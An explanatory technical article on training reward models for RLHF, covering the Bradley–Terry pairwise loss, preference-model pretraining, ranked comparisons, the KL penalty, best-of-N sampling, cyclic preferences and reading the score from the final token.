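# How reward models for RLHF are trained: preference-model pretraining, human-ranked pairs and the final-token score

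## What is a reward model, and what is it for?

A reward model is a language model modified to output a single number instead of text. It takes a prompt and a response as input, and the number, called the score, estimates how good people would find that response. Reward models are used mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training language models, such as chat assistants, on people's preferences. In RLHF, a second language model, the policy, writes the responses, and training shifts the policy toward responses that score higher. Anthropic calls reward models "preference models" in its papers.

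RLHF became famous with ChatGPT in late 2022 and is now one part of post-training, the methods developers apply to a language model after its basic training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) groups it with supervised fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. Reward models score qualities that such a program can't check, such as whether an explanation is clear or a reply is tactful.

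### The language model underneath

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023, *Qwen Technical Report*). Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that represent each token as a vector (a long list of numbers) and revise these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at each position with information from earlier positions. This vector is called the hidden state. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model has 40 layers, and each hidden state has 5,120 entries.

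A small final layer converts the hidden state into a probability for every token that might come next. The model generates text by drawing a token from those probabilities, appending it to the text so far and repeating. Replacing the final layer with one that outputs a single number gives the network the form of a reward model, but it needs training before the number is meaningful.

Language-model pretraining sets the network's parameters, its billions of adjustable numbers, by training it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) classes this as self-supervised training, because the right answers come from the text itself rather than from human labels. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else reliably. In an example from Lambert, Llama 3.1 405B Base is given the prompt "The president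 of the united states in 2006 was". Its output begins with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a model with full post-training, answers the same prompt in two sentences.

Supervised fine-tuning does the first part of that work. It keeps the objective of predicting the next token but changes the text to prompts paired with good answers, often written by people for the purpose. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts at this stage to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Imitation gives the model examples to copy but no indication of which departures from them matter. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, point out that the objective doesn't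 distinguish between inventing a fact and picking a different synonym. It also rewards the model for imitating the poor examples in the data along with the good ones.

### Why people compare responses instead of defining quality

Nobody has a formula for what makes a response good that a model could be trained on, and the approximations break down. ROUGE, a standard automatic metric for summaries, measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written reference. Stiennon and colleagues checked it against the judgements of labellers they had hired to compare summaries. On pairs from models with only supervised training, ROUGE gave a higher score to the summary the labellers preferred about 57% of the time. On pairs from their better, RLHF-trained model, agreement fell to about 50%, the level of chance, while their reward models still reached 62% on comparisons of that kind.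 ROUGE was therefore least informative about the better summaries, which a training signal has to tell apart for the policy to keep improving.

People can often recognise good work that they cannot define or produce. Christiano, Leike and colleagues built the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) for such cases. One example is a robot whose many joints and non-human shape make it impractical for a person to demonstrate the task. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues expected human feedback to help chat assistants most where people's intuitions are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize".

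Human preferences can be collected as marks out of ten or as choices between two responses. Marks would carry more information, but people give them inconsistently. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that labellers in early trials struggled to make fine distinctions with absolute numbers, and that tests on synthetic tasks suggested comparisons were almost as useful. Christiano and colleagues had reported much the same for video clips.

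Comparisons are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Bai and colleagues found only about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. A reward model that predicts held-out human choices with 70% accuracy therefore does about as well as one person would at predicting another's choices. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models matched the choices of the labellers who supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, just under the rate at which those labellers agreed with each other.

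### RLHF, step by step

The first step is to collect comparisons. In Anthropic's version, a crowdworker chats with an assistant, sees two responses at every turn, picks the better one and continues from there. Ouyang and colleagues instead had labellers rank four to nine responses to one prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. Each preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one.

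In the second step, developers train the reward model. They take a copy of a language model, replace its output layer as described above, and adjust the parameters to reduce a pairwise loss, which falls as the chosen response's score rises above the rejected one's. The reward model need not be the same size as the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter reward models even for a 175-billion-parameter policy, partly to save computation and partly because training a reward model as large as that policy could be unstable.

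The third step trains the policy. It writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the complete response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, in these papers usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model exists so that this loop can run without people. Ziegler and colleagues' policies wrote 2 million responses in training, while their labellers made at most 60,000 choices for any one task, so the reward model gave more than thirty scores for every human choice.

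Developers do not usually train on the bare score. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the model that the policy started as:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y the response and r the reward model's score. The policy writes y with probability π(y|x), the frozen starting model would write it with probability π₀(y|x), and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the starting model:

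KL(π ‖ π₀) = average over y drawn from π of log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

The KL penalty is zero when the policy and the starting model give every response the same probability, and it grows as the policy comes to favour responses that the starting model would rarely write. If the policy is twenty times as likely as the starting model to write some response, the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 3, so with a penalty coefficient of β = 0.04 the response's score drops by about 0.12.

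Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of response, and it keeps the policy's outputs similar to the text the reward model trained on, since scores for very different text may be worthless. In some of Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, labellers judged only whether a story continuation was cheerful or vivid, so the penalty also served to keep the continuations coherent and on topic.

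It is less clear how much the penalty matters in practice. Ziegler and colleagues set β to 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts, and the Qwen team used 0.04. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used 0.001 and suspected that they could have done without the penalty, because the divergence in their runs typically stayed below 100, which made the deduction less than 0.1. The coefficients are only loosely comparable because the scale of the scores differs between projects, but a hundredfold range suggests that developers had no settled view of how strong the penalty should be.

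PPO needs four networks at once. Bai and colleagues' Qwen report lists them as the policy, the reward model, the value model and the reference model, which is the frozen starting model. The value model estimates the expected reward, which helps PPO tell a good response from an average one.

Developers may then repeat this process. As the policy changes, its responses become less like the ones people compared, so the reward model has less relevant training data for scoring them. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic addressed this by giving crowdworkers newly trained policies to use, collecting new comparisons and retraining both models, roughly once a week for about five weeks.

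### Best-of-N: using the score without reinforcement learning

A reward model can also improve responses without changing the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N responses to the same prompt and the user receives the one with the highest score. This needs no further training, but every answer requires generating N responses. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used it, most often with N = 16, to show crowdworkers better responses when collecting a second batch of comparisons. The workers pointed out that these conversations were slower.

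Best-of-N is also useful in research because researchers can test a scoring rule without a reinforcement learning run, which takes more compute and is less stable. Stiennon and colleagues selected summaries by ROUGE and, separately, by their reward models, and asked labellers to judge the results. As N increased, selection by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner than selection by the reward models, and at a much lower quality. Reward-model scores can also rank whole models. Ouyang and colleagues chose the final version of their supervised model by its reward-model score on held-out prompts.

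### From simulated robots to chat assistants

Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, applied the method to Atari games and simulated robots before it was used on language. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and chose the better one, while a reward function fitted to their choices was used to train the game-playing agent or the robot. With about an hour of this feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, for which the researchers saw no clear way to write a reward by hand. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, stress how much changed when the method was applied to text, since conversation lacks the definite idea of success that control problems usually have.

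Ziegler and colleagues made that move in 2019 with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They built the reward model on the pretrained language model itself, reasoning that judging text requires an understanding of language. Labellers picked the best of four texts each time. For continuing stories in a particular style, 5,000 such choices were enough to train a model whose continuations people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarisation went less well. After 60,000 choices, the trained model mostly copied, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. The labellers liked these summaries. The researchers had told them to penalise inaccuracy but had given no instruction about copying, and spotting a copied sentence may have been a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. The reward model had learned the labellers'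 working habits, which differed slightly from what the researchers wanted it to learn.

Stiennon and colleagues responded mostly by improving the data. They trained and monitored their labellers closely, collected comparisons in large batches and switched to pairwise comparisons. They released 64,832 of these comparisons. Labellers preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF policy to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large.

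Good comparisons took a long time to collect, however, and that training set alone took thousands of hours of labellers' time. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tried to reduce the number needed by adding a stage called preference-model pretraining, in which the future reward model first trains on preferences already implicit in public websites. Bai and colleagues used the stage in Anthropic's RLHF work the next year, and the Qwen team adopted it in 2023, starting from a pretrained Qwen model of the same size. The stage is optional. Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT's reward model without it, going directly from a supervised model to human rankings.

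With the extra stage, the training of a reward model runs as follows:

1. Language-model pretraining on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens of ordinary text. Askell and colleagues used 400 billion tokens, and the largest model in the 2023 Qwen report used 3 trillion.
2. Preference-model pretraining on millions of comparisons, which Askell and colleagues drew from Stack Exchange, Reddit and the edit history of Wikipedia.
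3. Fine-tuning on pairs that people have ranked, typically tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected about 162,000 comparisons in all, and Askell and colleagues tested this stage with as few as 500.

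## How do human rankings become a training signal?

Labellers only choose between responses, but the reward model has to give each response a numerical score. Developers usually convert the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and that can also rank sports teams from their match results. It assumes that each response has a hidden score and that the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one response to the other. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible.

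### From a choice to a loss

The model turns each score r into a positive strength, exp(r). A response's chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths combined:

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r_A) leaves an expression that depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

When A and B have equal scores, the probability P that people choose A is one half, and it approaches 1 as A's score rises further above B's. Rearranging the formula gives r_A − r_B = log[P / (1 − P)], so the difference in scores is the logarithm of the odds that people choose A.

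For a pair that a labeller has already judged, good scores are those that give the labeller's choice a high probability. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected) = log(1 + exp(r_bad − r_good))

Here r_good is the score of the chosen response and r_bad is the score of the rejected one. The logarithm is convenient because it turns the product of the probabilities of independent choices into a sum. Askell and colleagues average this loss over the pairs in a batch.

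If the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, the model gives the labeller's choice a probability of about 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. If the rejected response scores 1 point higher, the loss is 1.31.

| Score gap (chosen minus rejected) | Probability of the labeller's choice | Loss | Pull on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
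| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |

The last column comes from the gradient, which specifies how training should change each parameter to reduce the loss. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Prior Constraints-based Reward Model Training for Aligning Large Language Models*, write it as a product of two factors:

gradient of the loss = −(1 − P) × gradient of (r_good − r_bad)

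The second factor is the change in parameters that widens the gap between the two scores. The first factor is the weight given to that change, and it equals the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome. A pair with a gap of −1 therefore gets about 2.7 times the weight of a pair with a gap of 1, and pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide gap contribute almost nothing. As a result, training concentrates on the model's mistakes and also on the labellers' mistakes, since a mislabelled pair is indistinguishable from a badly ordered one. The weight never exceeds 1, which limits the damage from any single wrong label.

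For a pair with a single label, widening the gap between the two responses' scores always lowers the loss. Zhou and colleagues argue that this leads reward models to put large gaps between responses that hardly differ. They add a term to the loss that caps the gap, with a lower cap for responses of similar length or meaning. Accuracy rose only slightly, but on a dialogue task the resulting policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, was 2.48 points higher than with ordinary RLHF. Random or fixed caps made accuracy slightly worse.

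Conflicting choices limit the gap even without such a term. If people choose A in 73% of many comparisons with B, the average loss is lowest at a gap of 1, where the choices of A push the gap up as strongly as the choices of B push it down. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites a large body of statistical work showing that such fitting recovers the true scores when the data follow the Bradley–Terry model.

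Those results mostly concern contestants who meet many times. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts a chatbot leaderboard, where 130 models averaged more than 26,000 comparisons each, with reward-model data, where a response typically appears in one comparison. A single comparison gives very little information about a response. Reward modelling still works because one network computes all the scores from features of the text, so a choice between two explanations also changes the scores of similar explanations. Sun and colleagues prove that scores fitted this way converge on the true ones, up to an added constant, as comparisons accumulate. Their proof takes the features as given and assumes that a true score exists and varies smoothly with them.

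### Only differences count

Adding 10 to both scores in a pair changes neither the probability nor the loss. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, shows that the added amount can even vary from prompt to prompt. For any function c of the prompt x:

[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

The zero point is therefore arbitrary. Two reward models can be compared by how they order a pair of responses, or by the gap they put between them, but not by the scores they give a single response. If one model gives a response 2.3 and another gives it 0.4, the first does not necessarily rate it more highly. Scores from the same model also can't be compared across prompts, because comparisons between responses to the same prompt never fix the offset between prompts. A poem that scores 3 is not necessarily better than a piece of tax advice that scores 1. Before reinforcement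 learning began, Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model's scores so that the labellers' own example answers averaged zero, which left every preference unchanged.

Comparing responses to different prompts would fix the offsets relative to one another. Sun and colleagues tried this with labels from an existing reward model instead of people, and the mixed pairs produced better reward models than same-prompt pairs did. The benefit was largest when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality. But the labeling model could score a poem and tax advice on one scale, and it is less clear that a person could do so reliably.

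Unlike the zero point, the unit has a definite meaning. A gap of 1 corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1, provided the model's probabilities are accurate. This makes it possible to convert scores to Elo ratings, the system familiar from chess, which uses the same curve with a different unit:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^[(E_B − E_A)/400])

Matching the two formulas gives E_A − E_B = (400 / ln 10) × (r_A − r_B). A reward-model gap of 1 equals about 174 Elo points, and a gap of 2 equals about 347, which corresponds to winning 88% of comparisons.

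### Rankings, ties and strong preferences

A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 preference pairs because each response beats every one ranked below it. With four responses, the first beats three others, the second beats two and the third beats one, for a total of six pairs.

Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all such pairs into one dataset, and their reward model overfitted in a single pass through it. Each response belongs to K − 1 pairs, so in a nine-way ranking the same text could drive eight updates. They then kept all the pairs from a prompt together in one batch and averaged their losses. This saved computation because the network scored each response once and reused the score in every pair. Accuracy on held-out pairs also improved considerably. Lambert notes that averaging also keeps prompts with more responses from dominating the loss. A nine-way ranking has six times as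 many pairs as a four-way one.

The pairs in a ranking are not independent judgements, because putting A above B and B above C also puts A above C. The Plackett–Luce model, which Zhou and colleagues give as the general form of Bradley–Terry, avoids counting the implied pair as an extra judgement. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the responses, then the best of the remainder, and so on. For three responses with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the top one is chosen first with probability 0.67 and the middle one is chosen next with probability 0.73, so the whole ranking has a probability of 0.49. With two responses, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

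Neither formula accounts for ties. Ouyang and colleagues' interface encouraged labellers to mark a tie when two responses seemed about equally good, but the researchers dropped the tied pairs from training. This discards evidence that the two scores should be close. Counting a tie as half a win for each response would use that evidence, because the loss would be lowest when the two scores are equal.

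Labellers can often also indicate how strongly they prefer a response. Anthropic used these ratings only as a filter in its 2022 RLHF work: it discarded the comparisons with the weakest rating and weighted the rest equally. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes three ways of putting the strength into the loss. The best known comes from Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, and requires the chosen response to win by a margin m that grows with the strength of the preference:

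loss = log(1 + exp(m − (r_good − r_bad)))

Adding a margin of 1 raises the loss at a score gap of 1 from 0.31 to 0.69, and training keeps widening the gap with a gradient at half its maximum size. A second method multiplies the loss by a weight, such as 3 for a strong preference and 1 for a weak one. A third replaces the certain label with a probability, such as 0.95 for the strongest preference and 0.65 for the weakest. With these soft labels, the loss is lowest at a finite gap, about 2.9 for a label of 0.95 and 0.6 for a label of 0.65.

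In all three methods the developer picks the numbers. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which is about training the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, spaces its margins equally by default. This treats the step from a slight to a moderate preference as equal to the step from moderate to strong, but labellers may not use the scale that way. *Beyond Binary Preferences* objects more broadly that none of these losses follows from an account of how people assign such ratings. It proposes ordinal regression, a standard statistical method that treats ratings as intervals of an underlying preference and learns the boundaries between them from the data. A tie can then have its own interval. Training with margins also means that a gap no longer equals the log-odds of a choice, so the Elo conversion stops working.

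### When does comparison beat imitation?

A simpler way to use a preference pair is to train a language model to imitate the chosen response, without using the rejected one. To test whether the comparison adds anything, Askell and colleagues trained one set of models this way and another with the pairwise loss, at sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They treated an imitation model's choice between two texts as the one to which it gave the higher average log-probability per token, because a total would penalise longer responses.

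They expected the answer to depend on the task. In what they called ranked tasks, responses lie on a scale from worse to better:

- Summarisation, with pairs from Stiennon and colleagues' human comparisons.
- HellaSwag, a test of common sense in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a described event.
- Utilitarianism, part of a benchmark called Ethics, in which the model judges which of two scenarios is more pleasant for the person in it.

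In binary tasks a response is either right or wrong. Askell and colleagues used Lambada, which asks for the missing last word of a passage, and four other parts of Ethics, which cover commonsense morality, deontology, justice and virtue. They also built a test of code correctness from about 500,000 Python functions on GitHub. Their models wrote new versions of each function, and they used the functions' own tests to determine which versions worked. For these tasks they kept the pairwise loss, pairing a right answer with a wrong one, although they acknowledged that predicting correctness directly would be more natural.

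Comparison training did much better than imitation on all three ranked tasks, and its lead tended to grow with model size. On the binary tasks, the two methods performed about equally. In the code test, the researchers drew 100 samples per function and checked how often each method's top choice among k samples was correct. The two methods had similar results, and some of the preference models' success rates fell as k grew, because a larger set of samples was more likely to include an incorrect program that the model scored highly.

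Askell and colleagues argue that imitation wastes most of a ranked dataset. A developer must either keep only the best responses, which leaves little data, or train the model to copy mediocre ones. A model that learns from comparisons can still use a pair of mediocre responses. On binary tasks, every correct answer is worth copying, so imitation wastes less data.

The pattern is clear, but Askell and colleagues also raise another possible explanation for it. Imitation had an unusual advantage on two of the binary tasks, because their code models had already trained on a great deal of Python, and predicting the next word of a passage is exactly what pretraining teaches. They suggested this as a reason why their result differed from earlier work on mathematics problems, where training a model to recognise correct solutions had helped. The cleanest evidence is probably the Ethics benchmark,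 where comparison did better on the one ranked part and made little difference on the other four. Even so, there were only three ranked tasks, and deciding which tasks counted as ranked was partly a matter of judgement. HellaSwag marks one continuation as correct, but Askell and colleagues called it ranked because the other continuations are less sensible rather than strictly wrong.

The finding favours reward models for chat assistants, since most requests to an assistant can be answered better or worse. Binary comparisons proved useful in another stage of training, preference-model pretraining.

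### Can one number carry a preference?

Everything so far assumes that each response has a score and that people's choices depend on the difference between scores. Suppose people prefer explanation A to B because it is more accurate, B to C because it is clearer, and C to A because it is shorter. The scores would have to satisfy r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A, which is impossible. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), human preferences form such cycles when different attributes dominate different comparisons.

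If each of the three preferences in the cycle holds 73% of the time, a Bradley–Terry model does best by giving all three responses the same score. It then predicts 50% for every pair, so it has learned nothing from the regular pattern in the data. Its average loss is 0.69, compared with 0.58 for a model that predicted the true probabilities.

Reward scores may not fit human preferences exactly, even when those preferences give a consistent order. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that an exact fit is possible only if the log-odds of the preferences sum to zero around every loop of comparisons. For example, if people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, each choice has log-odds of about 1, so they must choose A over C with log-odds of about 2, or 88% of the time. If they choose A over C only 73% of the time, no scores fit exactly, even though the majority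 preferences still rank A first, B second and C third. Developers fit the model anyway, and the paper shows that when annotators attend to only some qualities of a response, the scores can reverse the ranking that people would reach on careful reflection.

Passing this test would not prove the scores are right. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* points out that raters' habitual preference for concise answers or familiar formats fits Bradley–Terry scores perfectly. A reward model can represent this habit without error and still give the worse response a higher score whenever the habit outweighs the difference in quality.

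Annotators probably disagree with each other more often than they contradict themselves. According to Sun and colleagues, the standard model assumes that each response has one true score, that each annotator perceives this score with a personal bias, and that the differences between biases follow a fixed bell-shaped curve, the logistic distribution. (A Gaussian curve gives a similar model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone.) The model therefore treats disagreement as noise around the true score. If 60% of people always want a short answer and 40% always want a detailed one, the model scores the short answer 0.41 higher, which represents a mild preference that none of them has.

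Pairwise data look the same whether people fall into these two camps or everyone picks the short answer 60% of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that identifying such groups requires rankings of three or more responses. Ouyang and colleagues collected such rankings but split them into pairs.

Asking each labeller for a full ranking prevents cycles within that labeller's preferences, but pooling rankings from labellers who disagree can still create them. Suppose one labeller ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three labellers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

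Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the held-out group's preferences with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for labellers whose choices were in the training data. Most of what the models had learned therefore carried over to new people, at least among contractors hired and instructed by the same company. Preferences among the wider public might differ more.

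### Models that drop the single score

One way to address these problems is to have the model read both responses at once. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) put the prompt and both responses into one text and fine-tuned a language model to answer with the letter A or B. The predicted preference for response A is the probability of A divided by the combined probability of A and B. Because the model doesn't score each response separately, its predictions can form cycles. It may also favour whichever response comes first, so Dong and colleagues randomised the order in training.

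On RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with a known better answer, this pairwise model reached 94.7% accuracy on reasoning, compared with 86.4% for a Bradley–Terry model built from the same version of Llama 3 and the same data. The other differences were small: the pairwise model scored 89.7% against 87.8% on safety, 65.8% against 65.1% on difficult chat, and 98.3% against 99.4% on ordinary chat. Cyclic preferences are unlikely to explain the gain in reasoning, where one answer is usually correct. Comparing two solutions side by side may make an error easier to find. The pairwise model also kept its ability to answer in words, whereas the Bradley–Terry model had to learn a new output layer.

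Pairwise models are expensive when there are many candidates. Scoring 16 responses takes 16 evaluations, but comparing every pair takes 120. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid this cost by giving each response a short vector in place of a score. In the simplest version the vector has two entries, v = (v₁, v₂), and the log-odds that people prefer A to B are:

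s(A over B) = v₁(A) · v₂(B) − v₂(A) · v₁(B)

Swapping A and B flips the sign, as it should. If the second entry is always 1, the formula becomes v₁(A) − v₁(B), the ordinary Bradley–Terry difference. If three responses have vectors of length 1 pointing 120 degrees apart, each beats the next with log-odds of 0.87, forming a cycle. Vectors with more entries can represent more complicated preferences, and the network still needs to process each response only once.

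Zhang and colleagues tested this model on four sets of cycles. They built the cycles around qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, using UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated responses. The model was 100% accurate on every set, while Bradley–Terry models scored between 50% and 63%. A model that gives each response a single score can get at most two of the three pairs in a cycle right, so the Bradley–Terry models could not have exceeded about 67%. The experiment confirms that vectors can represent cycles, but it did not measure how often cycles occur in people's judgements of chatbots.

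The results on ordinary preferences are less decisive. On RewardBench, the vectors raised average accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter base model, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. When Zhang and colleagues used the larger models to train a policy, the vector version beat GPT-4 Turbo 41.6% of the time after three rounds, compared with 40.9% for the Bradley–Terry version. Its responses were also about a fifth longer, and after a correction for length it won less often, 39.5% compared with 42.6%.

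Giving up the single score also changes what training can aim for, because no response is best when preferences form a cycle. One proposal, Nash learning from human feedback, treats training as a game between two policies and looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average. In a perfect three-way cycle, that policy would give each response a third of the time. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) separates preferences into a part that scores can express and a cyclic remainder.

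By contrast, Sun and colleagues argue that Bradley–Terry requires more than developers need. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so accurate probabilities are unnecessary. They propose an ordinary classifier that sees one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. The classifier's log-odds serve as the score. Across more than 12,000 training runs, in which an existing reward model supplied the labels, the classifiers generally selected better responses, though Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

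Human labels are probably noisier than that. If every pair had a correct answer and labellers erred independently, the 73% agreement among Ouyang and colleagues' labellers would imply that each was wrong about 16% of the time. The simulation therefore favours the classifier for realistic data, although the simulated labels came from a single scoring model and so contained no cycles or conflicting tastes.

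The argument from order also applies less well to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the size of the gaps between rewards matters as well as their direction. Dong and colleagues show that the ideal policy there multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Widening the gaps between the best responses' rewards keeps their order but makes the policy concentrate more on the top few.

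## Why is the score read from the final token, and how?

A language model computes a hidden state at every token, but a response needs only one score. Developers therefore pick one position or combine several, a step researchers call pooling. They usually use the last position. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, calls final-token scoring the standard approach in RLHF but argues that it discards useful information from every earlier position.

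### From hidden state to score

Building the readout and using it takes five steps:

1. Remove the language model's output layer, which predicts the next token.
2. Put a scalar head in its place. This consists of a list of weights w, one for each entry of the hidden state, and a single number b, the bias.
3. Join the prompt and the response into one text and run it through the network once.
4. Take h, the hidden state that the top layer produces at the last real token.
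5. Compute the score as r = w·h + b.

The dot product w·h multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds up the results. If h were (0.5, −1, 2), w were (1, 0.5, 0.25) and b were 0.1, the score would be 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. The same arithmetic applies to real hidden states, which have thousands of entries.

The scalar head is far smaller than the output layer it replaces. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the output layer has a weight for every combination of vocabulary token and hidden-state entry, about 778 million in total, while a scalar head would have 5,121 parameters. Because the head can only combine information already in h, developers normally train the layers beneath it as well.

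The head starts with random weights. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation system in open code and documented the small decisions that the original paper left out. They draw each initial weight from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1/√(d + 1), where d is the number of entries in h. If those entries are typically about 1 in size, the first scores vary by about 1 however large the model is, so the untrained head doesn't start with extreme scores.

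Training on pairs can't determine the bias, because the pairwise loss depends only on differences between scores. Huang and colleagues set the bias after training so that the human-written summaries had an average score of zero.

More elaborate heads help little. In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained reward models for responses about images and videos, using different heads on the same 4-billion-parameter model. A linear head averaged 64.0% across six benchmarks. Five small two-layer networks averaged between 60.5% and 64.8%, depending on the mathematical function between the layers, and only one beat the linear head.

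A linear head also makes the score easier to break down. Each transformer layer adds to the hidden state, so the final score is a sum of contributions from the layers. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, applied the head's weights to the hidden state after every layer to find where the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses appears. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a public reward model with 32 layers, the gap reached half its final size about 90% of the way through, or around layer 29. In ArmoRM, a model of similar size whose head predicts 19 separate qualities, the gap reached that point between 64% and 78% of the way through, depending on the kind of comparison.

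Despite these measurements, the early layers may be preparing information in a form that the head's weights don't pick up. Nadaf also swapped individual components' outputs between the chosen and rejected responses and measured how much the score changed. The components that contributed most to the sum were not the ones whose replacement changed the score most. The average rank correlation between contribution and swap effect was −0.26 for the Skywork model and −0.03 for ArmoRM.

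### Why the last position?

At each position, a transformer's attention layer takes a weighted average of information from other positions and adds it to the hidden state. Models that generate text apply a causal mask, which sets the weight of every later position to zero. Pretraining needs this mask because the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, and without the mask it could use the very token it is supposed to predict.

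As a result, the hidden state at position k depends only on tokens 1 to k. Suppose one response reads "Yes, you can delete that folder" and another reads "Yes, you can delete that folder after copying the licence file out of it". The hidden state at "folder" is the same in both responses, so a score read there would also be the same. In a text of n tokens, only the hidden state at position n depends on the whole text.

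Because of the mask, only the last position has access to the whole text, but experiments are still needed to find out which readout works best. An average over all positions includes the last one, and training could adapt the network to put useful information at every position. Experiments are also needed to choose between the last token of the response and a special end token placed after it, because both positions have access to the whole response.

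### Does an end token help?

An end token gives every response the same final token. Without it, the score might be read from a full stop, a closing bracket or half a word. Askell and colleagues compared models trained with an end token in both preference-model pretraining and fine-tuning with models trained without it in either stage. They reused their models' existing start-of-sequence token as the end token and noted that many other tokens would work.

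The token clearly improved performance, with and without preference-model pretraining, and results were similar on all the fine-tuning datasets. However, the main text of the same paper says only that the token "sometimes improves performance".

Askell and colleagues offer two explanations for why an end token helps. First, one or two extra words can change or reverse the meaning of a statement, so a definite marker that the text is over is useful. Second, without an end token, the model has to produce a score at every position where the text might end and also predict whether it does, even though a full stop looks the same in the middle of a response as at the end.

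Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, got the opposite result. They trained reward models from LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, on Anthropic's public comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, about 91,000 pairs in total. They compared four readouts:

- the hidden state at the last token of the text
- the hidden state at an end token placed after it
- the average of the hidden states at all positions
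- the maximum of each hidden-state entry over all positions

The last text token gave the highest accuracy throughout, clearly ahead of the end token. Taking the maximum gave the lowest accuracy, perhaps because a single extreme value anywhere in the text can determine an entry. The finished model reached 73.0% accuracy on helpfulness and 72.5% on harmlessness using the last text token.

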